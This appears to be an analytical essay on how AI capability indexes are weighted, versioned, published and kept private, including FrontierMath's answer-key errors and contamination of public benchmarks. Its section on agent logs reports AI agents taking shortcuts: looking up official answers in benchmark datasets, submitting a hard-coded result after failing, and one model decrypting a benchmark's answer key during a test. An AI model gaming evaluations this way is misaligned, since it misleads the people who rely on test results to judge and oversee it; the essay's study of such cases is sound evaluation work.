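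| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA: operating business software | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf: reasoning about long documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: code changes that a project should accept | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0: command-line tasks | 66 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research workflows | 70 | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2: the hardest of a set of physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
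| General | AA-Omniscience: facts, with credit for not guessing | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond: expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Some tasks count for far more than others. Each of the 40 physics problems is worth a quarter of a point on the index, while each HLE-Diamond question is worth a hundredth of a point. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, a gap equal to four physics problems.

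AA-Briefcase also requires a conversion because its result is an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, calculated from head-to-head comparisons of models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 66%. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make every gap between models count twice as much, even though the test's official weight would still be 15%. A test's influence on the ranking depends on how far apart its scores are as well as on its weight, so a saturated test has little effect even before anyone removes it.

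The weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose model P scores 80 on public tests and 30 on private ones, while model Q scores 70 and 50.

| Weight of private tests | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 66 |
| 40% | 60 | 62 |
| 60% | 50 | 58 |

The two models switch ranks when private tests reach a third of the total, even though neither model has changed. Artificial Analysis raised the private share from 20% to 40% in September 2026 and to 60% in October, so its index has used the shares in all three rows.

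Much smaller choices can change the rankings at the top. Opus 5.5 beat Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and lost to it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The two tests have the same weight, so these results cancel out. Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from the coding test to the science test would have erased a one-point lead for Opus 5.5. There is no correct way to weight coding against science, and a company that uses AI only for programming has good reason to choose other weights.

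Open-weights models fell further behind the leader when version 5 arrived, and the new tests seem to have exposed a weakness in science and expert knowledge. Tuning for public tests may also have played a part, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weights model, was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public, so private questions do not explain the whole change.

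### Nine versions in a year

The company's changelog lists nine versions for 2026. These are the main changes:

| Version | Date | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Added tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics; removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench |
| 4.1 | June | Updated three agent tests; removed IFBench, a test of following instructions |
| 4.1.1 | August | Used a new model to grade three tests |
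| 4.2 | 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September | Added AutomationBench-AA in place of a customer-service test; updated Terminal-Bench |
| 4.3.1, 4.3.2 | September | Changed the judges and the calculation of Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | 27 October | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; revised three tests; removed three others |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded the physics problems |

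VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* points out that AI companies' marketing had often cited the three tests removed from the index in January. The index changed much faster in the autumn. By 27 October, none of the nine tests in the index on 3 September remained in the same form.

The revisions also shifted the whole scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 in June and 50 under version 4.3.

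The September changes were the most controversial because they came during the launch of GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed the model at 61 under version 4.1.1, which is evidently where R&D World got the figure it reported. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Artificial Analysis' commentary, which put Astra level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1. Version 4.2 came out the next day and put Astra 4 points ahead of Sol. Under version 4.3, in use by 9 September, Astra led Sol by 6 points and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place.

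Critics suspected that Artificial Analysis had changed the index because the first result, a tie between Astra and Sol, looked wrong. The tie was embarrassing because Astra ranked well above Sol among users and on other benchmarks. Some thought the new ranking was more accurate but still objected to changing a measurement after seeing the result, since an evaluator who does this only when a score looks odd will tend to confirm what people already believe. One suggestion was to update the index on a fixed schedule.

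Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had been working on version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. It brought some of them forward because models were improving quickly. The new tests did not all favour Astra. It led GDP.pdf, which received 10% of the weight, but Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led AA-Briefcase, which received 15%. Epoch AI's index, which uses different methods and mostly different tests, also put Astra 4 points ahead of Sol. The revised order was probably more accurate, but that doesn't settle the objection about timing. A schedule announced in advance would settle it, though it would sometimes leave a saturated test in place for a few more months.

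Keeping the old results visible would also help. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is now dated 9 September and shows the later scores, so readers cannot see that the company's first verdict on the model was different. Willison's quotation preserves part of the original.

By 17 November the top of the ranking had changed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than the original Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon follows with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Opus 5.5 had scored 58 in October, and the regraded physics problems may account for the extra point.

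### What one number hides

A single score works best when models that do well on some benchmarks also do well on the others, which is roughly true of language models. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. But Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second number useful and named it "Claudiness" because it represented strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

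Epoch AI publishes separate scores for some subjects. Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with an overall score of 170. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits capability into four dimensions and adds human results for comparison. Its numbers differ from Epoch AI's partly because it treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker.

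A model's results in particular subjects can matter more to a buyer than its overall rank. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on the index but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* shows each model's results in the four categories next to its total, which makes such strengths easier to spot.

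**Missing scores** are a bigger problem for Epoch AI, because its method uses whatever results exist. The calculation treats a missing score as if it would have been about average for that model. That assumption fails if developers report only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may happen and relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the problem. In the earlier example with difficulties 0 and 2, suppose a model scores 88% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. These results imply capabilities of 2 and 1 respectively, so a fair estimate lies between 1 and 2. If the developer publishes only the 88%, the estimate is 2.

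Coverage is also uneven because evaluators have limited time and money. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member explained that they prioritized the most advanced models, so smaller ones had more gaps. Epoch AI takes each model's best score on a benchmark across all the reasoning settings and hosts tried. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do at its best, but a model tested in six ways has more chances of a lucky result than one tested once.

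**Overlapping tests** can give one skill too much influence. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in Ho and colleagues' method, without adding any questions. Epoch AI's list includes two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld. Researchers could avoid this problem by using models' results on each question instead of whole tests, but for many benchmarks only the averages are available. Artificial Analysis limits the problem by fixing each category at 25% of its index, so a new coding test would have to share the weight of the existing ones. Tests in different categories can still overlap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts as coding and Terminal-Bench-Science as science, but both require a model to work through a command line, and together they make up a quarter of the index.

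### Retiring tests and keeping old scores

Some tests stay in use after they leave an index. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from its index in June but still runs it on new models. It has stopped reporting other tests altogether, such as AIME 2025, which covers competition mathematics. Epoch AI keeps very old tests in its calculation because they connect early models to later ones. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, can't distinguish between the best models of 2026, but it helps show how far ahead they are of those from 2023.

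Another option is to remove the easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of them. It removed every problem that each of seven leading models solved in all five attempts. This leaves more room for improvement but makes the score harder to interpret, because a model that gets 50% on these 40 problems would do considerably better on the full set.

An evaluator that changes its grading method but keeps the same questions can regrade saved answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this on a large scale in August, when it replaced several older grading models with one that agreed well with human markers. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, the largest increase was 2.7 points, and the company republished all its scores. It had to replace the model that graded its factual-knowledge test after Google phased that model out.

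Adding new questions is more expensive, because every model has to answer them. Running Astra through the version of the index in use on 3 September cost $3,013, and Artificial Analysis has hundreds of models in its database. Developers also withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer test them on anything new. Alongside version 5 of its main index, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale, so the company is freer to keep changing the tests in the main index.

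## The case for publishing every record

Supporters of full openness want outsiders to be able to regrade old answers, as Artificial Analysis could in August because it had saved them. A benchmark score is an average of hundreds or thousands of marks, and mistakes in those marks usually leave the average looking normal. Someone who sees only "70%" can't tell whether the harness rejected correct answers because of their formatting, an older model answered some of the questions, or an agent looked up the solutions, all of which have happened.

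Someone with the full record can trace a score to individual answers, re-mark those answers under a different rule, and repeat the test. Re-marking matters because people can reasonably disagree about the rule, as with METR's two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Published records also help people answer questions the original evaluator didn't ask. METR's study of whether software maintainers would accept models' code relied on Epoch AI's published runs, and Miller's method for comparing two models requires both models' results on every question. The strongest form of the case for openness is that nobody should trust a score unless outsiders can trace, regrade and reproduce it.

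### How close Epoch AI comes

Epoch AI comes fairly close to this standard on the benchmarks it runs itself. It uses Inspect, a free evaluation framework from the UK government. Inspect's log viewer shows every exchange with the model, how the harness marked each answer and how many tokens the model used. Anyone can download the scores as a spreadsheet or fetch them with a Python library.

The licence in Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) lets people reuse and redistribute the data if they credit the source. It doesn't cover the questions, which belong to the benchmarks' creators, or results from other organisations, which remain under their own terms. Running a test therefore doesn't always give an evaluator the right to publish the log, as with MATH Level 5.

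Publishing logs risks contamination, because a question followed by a correct answer is ideal training material. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, before they can open the log viewer. This reduces accidental collection by programs that gather training data, but it won't stop someone from copying the logs on purpose. The added risk is small for a benchmark whose questions anyone can already download, but publishing full logs for FrontierMath would expose its questions, most of which are private.

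Epoch AI also still hasn't published the promised links between results and exact versions of the code. In February 2025, it said that its internal system already had them and that it planned to publish them soon, but its FAQ still describes this as a plan. So only Epoch AI's staff can check exactly which code produced a score.

### What agent logs revealed

Logs are even more useful for evaluating agents, because a single final answer can follow dozens of actions. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton University, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks and published all the logs. OpenAI donated credits for testing its models. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, far more than the team could read, so the researchers used Docent on four of their nine benchmarks. Docent uses a language model to search transcripts for behaviour that the user describes.

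Some agents scored without doing the work. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, researchers found eight cases in which an agent located the official answer in the published dataset or in a paper. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes one in which the dataset appeared in Claude Sonnet 3.7's search results, and the model opened the benchmark's page and found the answer there. In a separate case, DeepSeek V3 was asked to reproduce a paper's results, failed to render a file, and submitted a hard-coded value instead.

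The failures were just as varied. A web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details online, although a customer would much prefer the first. Some agents paid for flights with the wrong card. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file. Kapoor and colleagues can't say how many of those tasks the agents would otherwise have solved, but at least some of the zeros may be due to faults in the test setup.

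The most serious problem the log analysis found was in TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service. Its official scaffold shows the model a few worked examples before each task, and some of those examples came from the test itself. The researchers noticed this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded every result from that scaffold. Without the log analysis, they might have published inflated scores. The leaked examples had been in the benchmark's official code all along, so publication makes such errors possible to find but doesn't ensure that anyone checks for them.

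Automated reading makes it practical to examine transcripts, but it isn't perfect. The researchers checked three samples of 31 to 49 flagged transcripts by hand and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the sample. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed, so the true number of shortcuts could be higher.

Publishing the logs also raises a concern about contamination. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues encrypt the logs to prevent automated scraping, but anyone can get the decryption script from their website. The encryption should stop an ordinary web crawler, but it is weaker protection against an agent that can run code. Claude Opus 4.6 has already decrypted BrowseComp's answer key during a test.

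### A common format for results

Evaluators publish their results in incompatible formats, and missing details can make two scores impossible to compare. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with the HELM harness and 48.8 with lm-evaluation-harness. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Hugging Face researchers traced the difference to the harnesses only after a lengthy investigation.

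Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a standard format that would have made the cause obvious. They also run a public database, to which anyone can contribute results. Each evaluation run gets its own file, and the format has five blocks:

| Block | What it records | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from elsewhere | Separates self-reported scores from independent ones |
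| Model and access | The model's standard name, its developer, and the hosting service or local software that ran it | The same model can score differently on different hosts |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, number of samples and similar choices | Shows whether two scores are comparable |
| Results | The score, its range, any margin of error, and whether higher or lower is better | Prevents people from misreading the number |
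| Item-level file (optional) | The prompt, reply, reference answer and mark for each task, plus an agent's tool calls | Lets outsiders check or change individual marks |

A separate field names the harness, so the two LLaMA scores can sit side by side with the reason for the difference attached.

The results block is less trivial than it looks. Researchers often measure how well a model predicts text by its *perplexity*, where lower is better:

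perplexity = e^(L/N)

L is the model's total prediction error on the text, and N is the text's length, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 when N is counted in tokens and 8.79 when it is counted in words, although L is the same. The second number is larger because a text contains fewer words than tokens, so L is divided by a smaller N. Someone who compared one model's 5.47 with another's 8.79 could easily think the first model was much better when the two were equally good.

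Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. A record based on faulty data stays in place with a retraction notice and a reason. If two valid runs disagree, the maintainers keep both and don't rule on which is correct. These procedures are largely untested, because the project had not yet faced a dispute over its data when Batzner and colleagues described them. Still, the principle is good. Under such a rule, Artificial Analysis' first verdict on GPT-6 Astra would have remained visible next to the revised one.

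By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, though many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers. Most results are average scores without the settings used, and more than 98% don't identify the hosting service. The format accepts incomplete records because a strict one would exclude most existing results. That is sensible for a new project, but such a collection can't provide the checks that supporters of openness want.

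OpenEval, a parallel project, organizes its records by question instead, and each entry contains the question with the models' replies, settings and scores. The collection has more than 225,000 questions and 8 million replies from 64 benchmarks. It covers far fewer benchmarks than Every Eval Ever, but its users can check the scoring.

### Dangerous answers and expensive tests

Some records are too dangerous to publish in full. If a benchmark tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a correct answer may be harmful, and the log of a successful cyberattack could serve as instructions. An evaluator could publish the settings and the mark for each question but withhold the text. Outsiders could then check the average and compare two models question by question, but they couldn't check whether the marks were fair. Every Eval Ever's item-level file requires the prompt, so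 under the current format this evaluator would have to leave out the whole file. For these records, confidential access for a few outside reviewers is probably the best substitute for full publication.

Cost is a weaker objection, since the main expense is running the tests, not publishing the results. Batzner and colleagues argue that sharing results saves money because others can reuse them. To estimate how much, they assume that each benchmark has 1,000 questions, with 100 tokens per question and 20 per answer, and that using a model as a judge adds 60% to the cost. At a mid-range model's prices, each evaluation costs $0.96, and reproducing all 230,000 evaluations would cost about $221,000. The estimate ranges from about $4,000 with a very cheap model and no judge to $368,000 with an expensive model.

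The true cost would be far higher, since reasoning models can write thousands of tokens for one answer, and agents cost even more. Kapoor and colleagues skipped one model on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000, and they ran most of their other tests only once. However, a shared result saves money only if its settings are close enough to what the next researcher needs, and most records in the database don't include their settings.

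### Running the test again

Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce published results by rerunning three small open-weights models on 14 HELM benchmarks. They compared the new scores with the official ones, question by question. The scores mostly agreed, but the exceptions show why averages aren't enough.

One benchmark asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the new one each drew 1,000 examples using the same recipe and the same random seed, a number meant to make a random choice repeatable, but the two sets had no questions in common. A different version of a data-handling library had ordered the rows differently before the draw. The question numbers still matched, so anyone comparing the runs by number would have compared answers to different questions. The researchers caught the problem because their format identifies each question by a code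 computed from its text.

On a reasoning benchmark, the official records for Pythia-6.9B contained only empty answers, all marked zero. The model had replied, but it began each reply with a line break, which the evaluation harness treated as a signal to stop, discarding everything after it. When the researchers ran the model with different software, it produced real answers and earned a few marks. From the official average alone, a reader would think the model couldn't do the task at all.

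Not every difference is an error. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed for all three models, which is plausible for a test run at a temperature of 1, which gives different answers each time. The smaller differences on other benchmarks remain unexplained. The records show that some of Pythia's answers changed, but not whether the cause was the hosting software, the numerical precision or something else.

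These models were easy to rerun because anyone can keep a copy of them, but a hosted model can change or disappear. Kapoor and colleagues found that when DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it the same day under the old name. Tests run through that service before and after that day appear to cover the same model, and nobody can repeat the earlier ones there.

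This limits reproducibility in a way that no publishing rule can fix. It also makes saved answers more valuable, because researchers can grade them again after the model is no longer available.

### How much is missing

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this information the public can find. It combined results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The combined data include about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The system then computes four signals.

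The *reproducibility* signal shows whether a result includes the temperature and maximum reply length, the minimum settings needed for a rerun. Agent tests also need a description of the evaluation plan and its limits. *Reporting completeness* is the share of 28 fields filled in for a benchmark, including its goals, scoring method and known limitations. *Provenance* records whether the developer or someone else reported the score, along with any risks associated with the benchmark. *Comparability* flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters. Scores from different organisations sometimes differ by this much.

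At least one of the minimum settings was missing in 96.5% of 50,461 cases, counting all scores reported for the same model, benchmark and metric as one case. The maximum length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and limits were always missing. GPT-5 was typical, with settings missing from 202 of its 213 results.

Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results. On average, the developers' entries included 0.0% of these settings and the third parties' included 16.6%. The comparison is useful because it covers the same models and benchmarks, but 180 pairs are a small part of the collection, and the third parties also left out most of the settings.

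These percentages describe the records in the database, and a missing setting may be public elsewhere. For example, Every Eval Ever's converter for Artificial Analysis copies scores, prices and speeds from the company's data feed, but the company lists its temperatures and length limits on a separate methodology page. Settings may also appear in a developer's technical report without being copied into the database with the score. The 96.5% figure therefore overstates how often evaluators fail to disclose their settings. It is better evidence that settings are rarely recorded with the scores, so readers have to look for them elsewhere.

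The test is lenient in another respect, because a result can pass without the exact code, the random seed or any information about the hardware. The rerun of HELM shows how much can go wrong even when more information is available.

The audit's figure for documentation should be read with even more caution. The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, or three of the 28 fields. Much of the information about benchmarks comes from cards that another program generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects the absence of a card. A benchmark without one could score 11% even if it had an excellent paper explaining its purpose and methods.

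The collection also over-represents English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models, and the software that matches different names for the same benchmark sometimes makes mistakes.

A high completeness score also doesn't mean that a benchmark is good. The system has no separate field for contamination, for example, so a benchmark could be almost fully documented even if its creators don't explain how they kept the questions out of training data. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present thorough paperwork as proof of a rigorous test, so they give no grades or pass marks, but they acknowledge that they can't fully prevent this misuse.

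## The case for keeping test questions private

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and a published benchmark becomes part of that text. Once models have learned from a test's questions, a rising score can mean that newer models are more capable or that they have seen more of the test, and the score alone doesn't show which. A benchmark has had more time to spread into the training data of newer models, so contamination tends to raise scores over time, just as progress would. Unlike a wrong answer key, contamination can't be fixed, because nobody can recall a question that other websites have copied.

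Developers can filter known benchmarks out of their training data, but a filter that looks for matching wording will miss translations, paraphrases and forum posts about the solutions. Outsiders can't check the filtering because the leading developers don't publish their training data.

Some of the clearest measurements concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 public coding tasks. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked models which file contained a bug, showing them only the bug's description. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Part of the gap may exist because the benchmark uses famous projects, which models know well anyway. OpenAI reported more direct evidence in February 2026, when it found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the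 problem for at least some tasks.

These results show that models have memorised parts of a public test, but not how many points this adds to their scores. High scores don't show this either. Before Artificial Analysis dropped three public tests from its index in January, the best models had reached 90% on one of them, MMLU-Pro, and 97% on another, AIME 2025. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* suggests contamination as one possible reason, but better models would also score this high.

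Supporters of private test questions can accept all this. If nobody outside a company can measure how much contamination has inflated a score, the safest test is one the model is unlikely to have seen.

### Private, interface-only and rotating tests

All but 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the published scores normally come from the private ones. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 problems, and Tier 4 contains the 43 hardest. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing adds almost nothing to a score.

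AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in the Artificial Analysis index, is also private. Each project has many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis grades the work against a list of criteria and compares models' work in pairs to judge the analysis and presentation. It has released one project, about due diligence on a company, with examples of submissions and grading, but that project doesn't count towards any model's score.

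Models play ARC Prize's scored games only through an interface, which sends them the current state of the game and receives their moves, so they never need a copy of the game itself. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The two models' scores, 0.43% and 0.18%, came from a "semi-private" set, but the replays ARC Prize linked to came from public demonstration games. Outsiders can therefore study how the models play, but not on the games that determined their scores.

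Other evaluators keep replacing their questions. LiveBench regularly adds new ones based on recent material such as competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench, which Artificial Analysis now lists as a legacy test, collects new problems from three programming-contest sites. Because each problem has a date, an evaluator can compare a model's results on problems published before and after the model's training data ends. A sudden drop suggests contamination, unless the newer problems are harder. Replacing questions is the most open of these designs, since the evaluator can publish old questions once they no longer count toward the score.

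Rotation takes constant work, though, and scores on different batches are comparable only if the evaluator reruns some older models. The work is especially expensive when experts have to write the questions and mark the answers. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave ten new research-level problems to four AI systems in 2026. Nature reported that specialists in the relevant fields judged the answers. According to Scientific American, the organisers paid these graders, who met at Harvard for two days. Testing the next generation of models would require new problems and another round of this skilled labour.

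### What reaches the developer's servers

Developers can still see test questions that are kept off the web, because an evaluator testing a hosted model sends the full question to the company that runs it. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but a developer that saved the question could pay an expert to solve it and train its next model on the solution.

Large developers' terms for business customers generally promise not to train on what customers send, and some developers offer to delete it quickly, but evaluators have no practical way to verify this. They can test an open-weights model on a host they trust more, as Epoch AI did with DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that staff used the hosting company Fireworks for data security, after finding that the model did equally well on public benchmarks there and on DeepSeek's own service. Fireworks returned so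 many errors that staff tested a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290. At a score near 50%, the smaller sample raises the standard error from about 3 percentage points to 5.

Closed models can usually be run only on servers their developer controls, so the developer can see the test prompts. Scale addresses this problem by listing a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, but it then needs new prompts to compare that developer's next model fairly. ARC Prize keeps a separate, fully private set for a competition in which entries run without internet access. This is much safer, but it works only for models whose makers are willing to hand them over.

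Evaluators also accept some exposure to publish quickly. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff typed private problems into developers' web apps because none of the models had an API yet. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff also tested GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website after the API kept timing out. The apps in the first of these tests had web search, which Epoch AI allows because the problems aren't online and looking up mathematical papers is legitimate. However, a model that searches the web may send parts of a problem to another company.

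Searching can also make a private problem easier than its author intended. According to a preliminary analysis in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a previously unsolved Tier 4 problem with help from a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

### How FrontierMath's errors came to light

The main drawback of keeping questions private is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them. This drawback can be serious, as with FrontierMath, where Epoch AI badly underestimated the number of faulty problems for a year and a half.

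| Date | Epoch AI's figure for faulty problems |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 7%, estimated at release |
| October 2025 | 2% known and not yet corrected; 10% assumed, to be cautious |
| 11 May 2026 | About a third flagged by an AI-assisted review |
| 12 June 2026 | 42% corrected or removed |

The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which tried to estimate how many problems models could solve. At least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%, on at least one attempt. The article estimated that unlimited further attempts would raise this to no more than 70%. Of the remaining 30%, it attributed 10 percentage points to errors and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. If 42% of the problems were faulty, that conclusion doesn't hold, because many that looked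 too hard may have had wrong answers in the key. The faulty problems aren't necessarily the unsolved ones, but a 42% error rate could explain nearly all of the 43% that no model had solved.

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. The grader for one was faulty, and a regrade showed that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had answered it correctly. Epoch AI also fixed the wording of a public sample problem after several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

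On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after people had checked the problems thoroughly. Version 2 followed a month later, with 147 of the original 350 problems corrected or removed. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. The error rates were similar, at 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4, but Epoch AI removed more than a third of the faulty Tier 4 problems and only 4% of the faulty problems in the lower tiers.

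In its newsletter, Epoch AI described the errors as small but critical, and reported that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. One would expect higher scores if the old answer keys had been rejecting correct answers. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The share of the rise that came from the corrections is harder to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score was about 35% before the update and 72.5% after it. The first figure matches 17 correct answers on the 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones, its new score would be 29 out of 41, or 71%. Even this extreme case is slightly below the reported score, so chance or different test settings probably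 contributed to the increase.

Epoch AI carried out the review itself. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI as the funder of a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, but gives no amount. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to most of the benchmark. The page lists $70,000 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for improvements to the benchmark in March 2025, more than a year before the review's results. Outsiders can't check the 42% figure or the corrections to the private problems, but the figure is fairly credible because it is embarrassing for Epoch AI.

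### Would publication have caught the errors sooner?

If all the problems had been public, any mathematician could have challenged an answer, and a researcher with the logs could have looked for problems on which several models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Since FrontierMath's answers are almost impossible to guess, that agreement would strongly suggest an error in the answer key. Epoch AI could do this too, but thousands of outsiders would have had more time and more varied expertise.

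Two benchmarks with public tasks still had serious faults after many people had used them. Human reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5 to 10% of its tasks were bad. In February 2026, OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that its model often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are faulty.

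Artificial Analysis's catalogue includes several other repaired public tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed environments and instructions from version 2.0, and HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 of the original 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The problem that Epoch AI corrected in FrontierMath's public sample in January 2026 belonged to a set dated February 2025, so it had probably been open to inspection for almost 11 months.

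Making questions public does little to help find errors if few people have the skill and a reason to check them. In 2026, AI systems seem to have become good enough to help check research-level mathematics. If the problems had been public, anyone could have run a similar review as soon as suitable models appeared, instead of waiting for Epoch AI. The errors would therefore probably have been corrected sooner, perhaps by months, but volunteers are unlikely to have found most of them in 2024. The problems and their solutions would also have been available as training data in the meantime.

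In the available evidence, faulty questions and contamination both seem to affect scores more than rankings. FrontierMath's errors lowered scores but left the ranking much the same, and removing contaminated tests in Zhu's study of AI prices changed the gaps between models more than their order. Someone who only wants to know which model is ahead can tolerate a fair amount of either problem, but an error rate of 42% gives a badly wrong answer to anyone asking whether AI can do research mathematics.

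### Ways to check a private test

Evaluators have options between publishing everything and asking for complete trust, and each gives outsiders evidence about a different problem.

| Option | What outsiders can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published sample | What the questions look like and how the evaluator marks them | Whether the private questions are equally sound |
| Holdout set | Whether a developer's models do better on the part it has seen | Whether the answer key is right |
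| Confidential outside audit | The error rate found by someone other than the evaluator | Whether the auditor missed anything |
| Cryptographic commitment | Whether the evaluator later changed the questions or answers | Whether they were any good to begin with |
| Release after retirement | Whether the old questions, marks and scores were right | Everything, for as long as the test is in use |

A published sample of test questions is useful and easy to provide, but it reveals little about the error rate. If an evaluator chose ten problems at random and one contained an error, that would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Evaluators usually choose samples to illustrate the test, so these samples are even weaker evidence.

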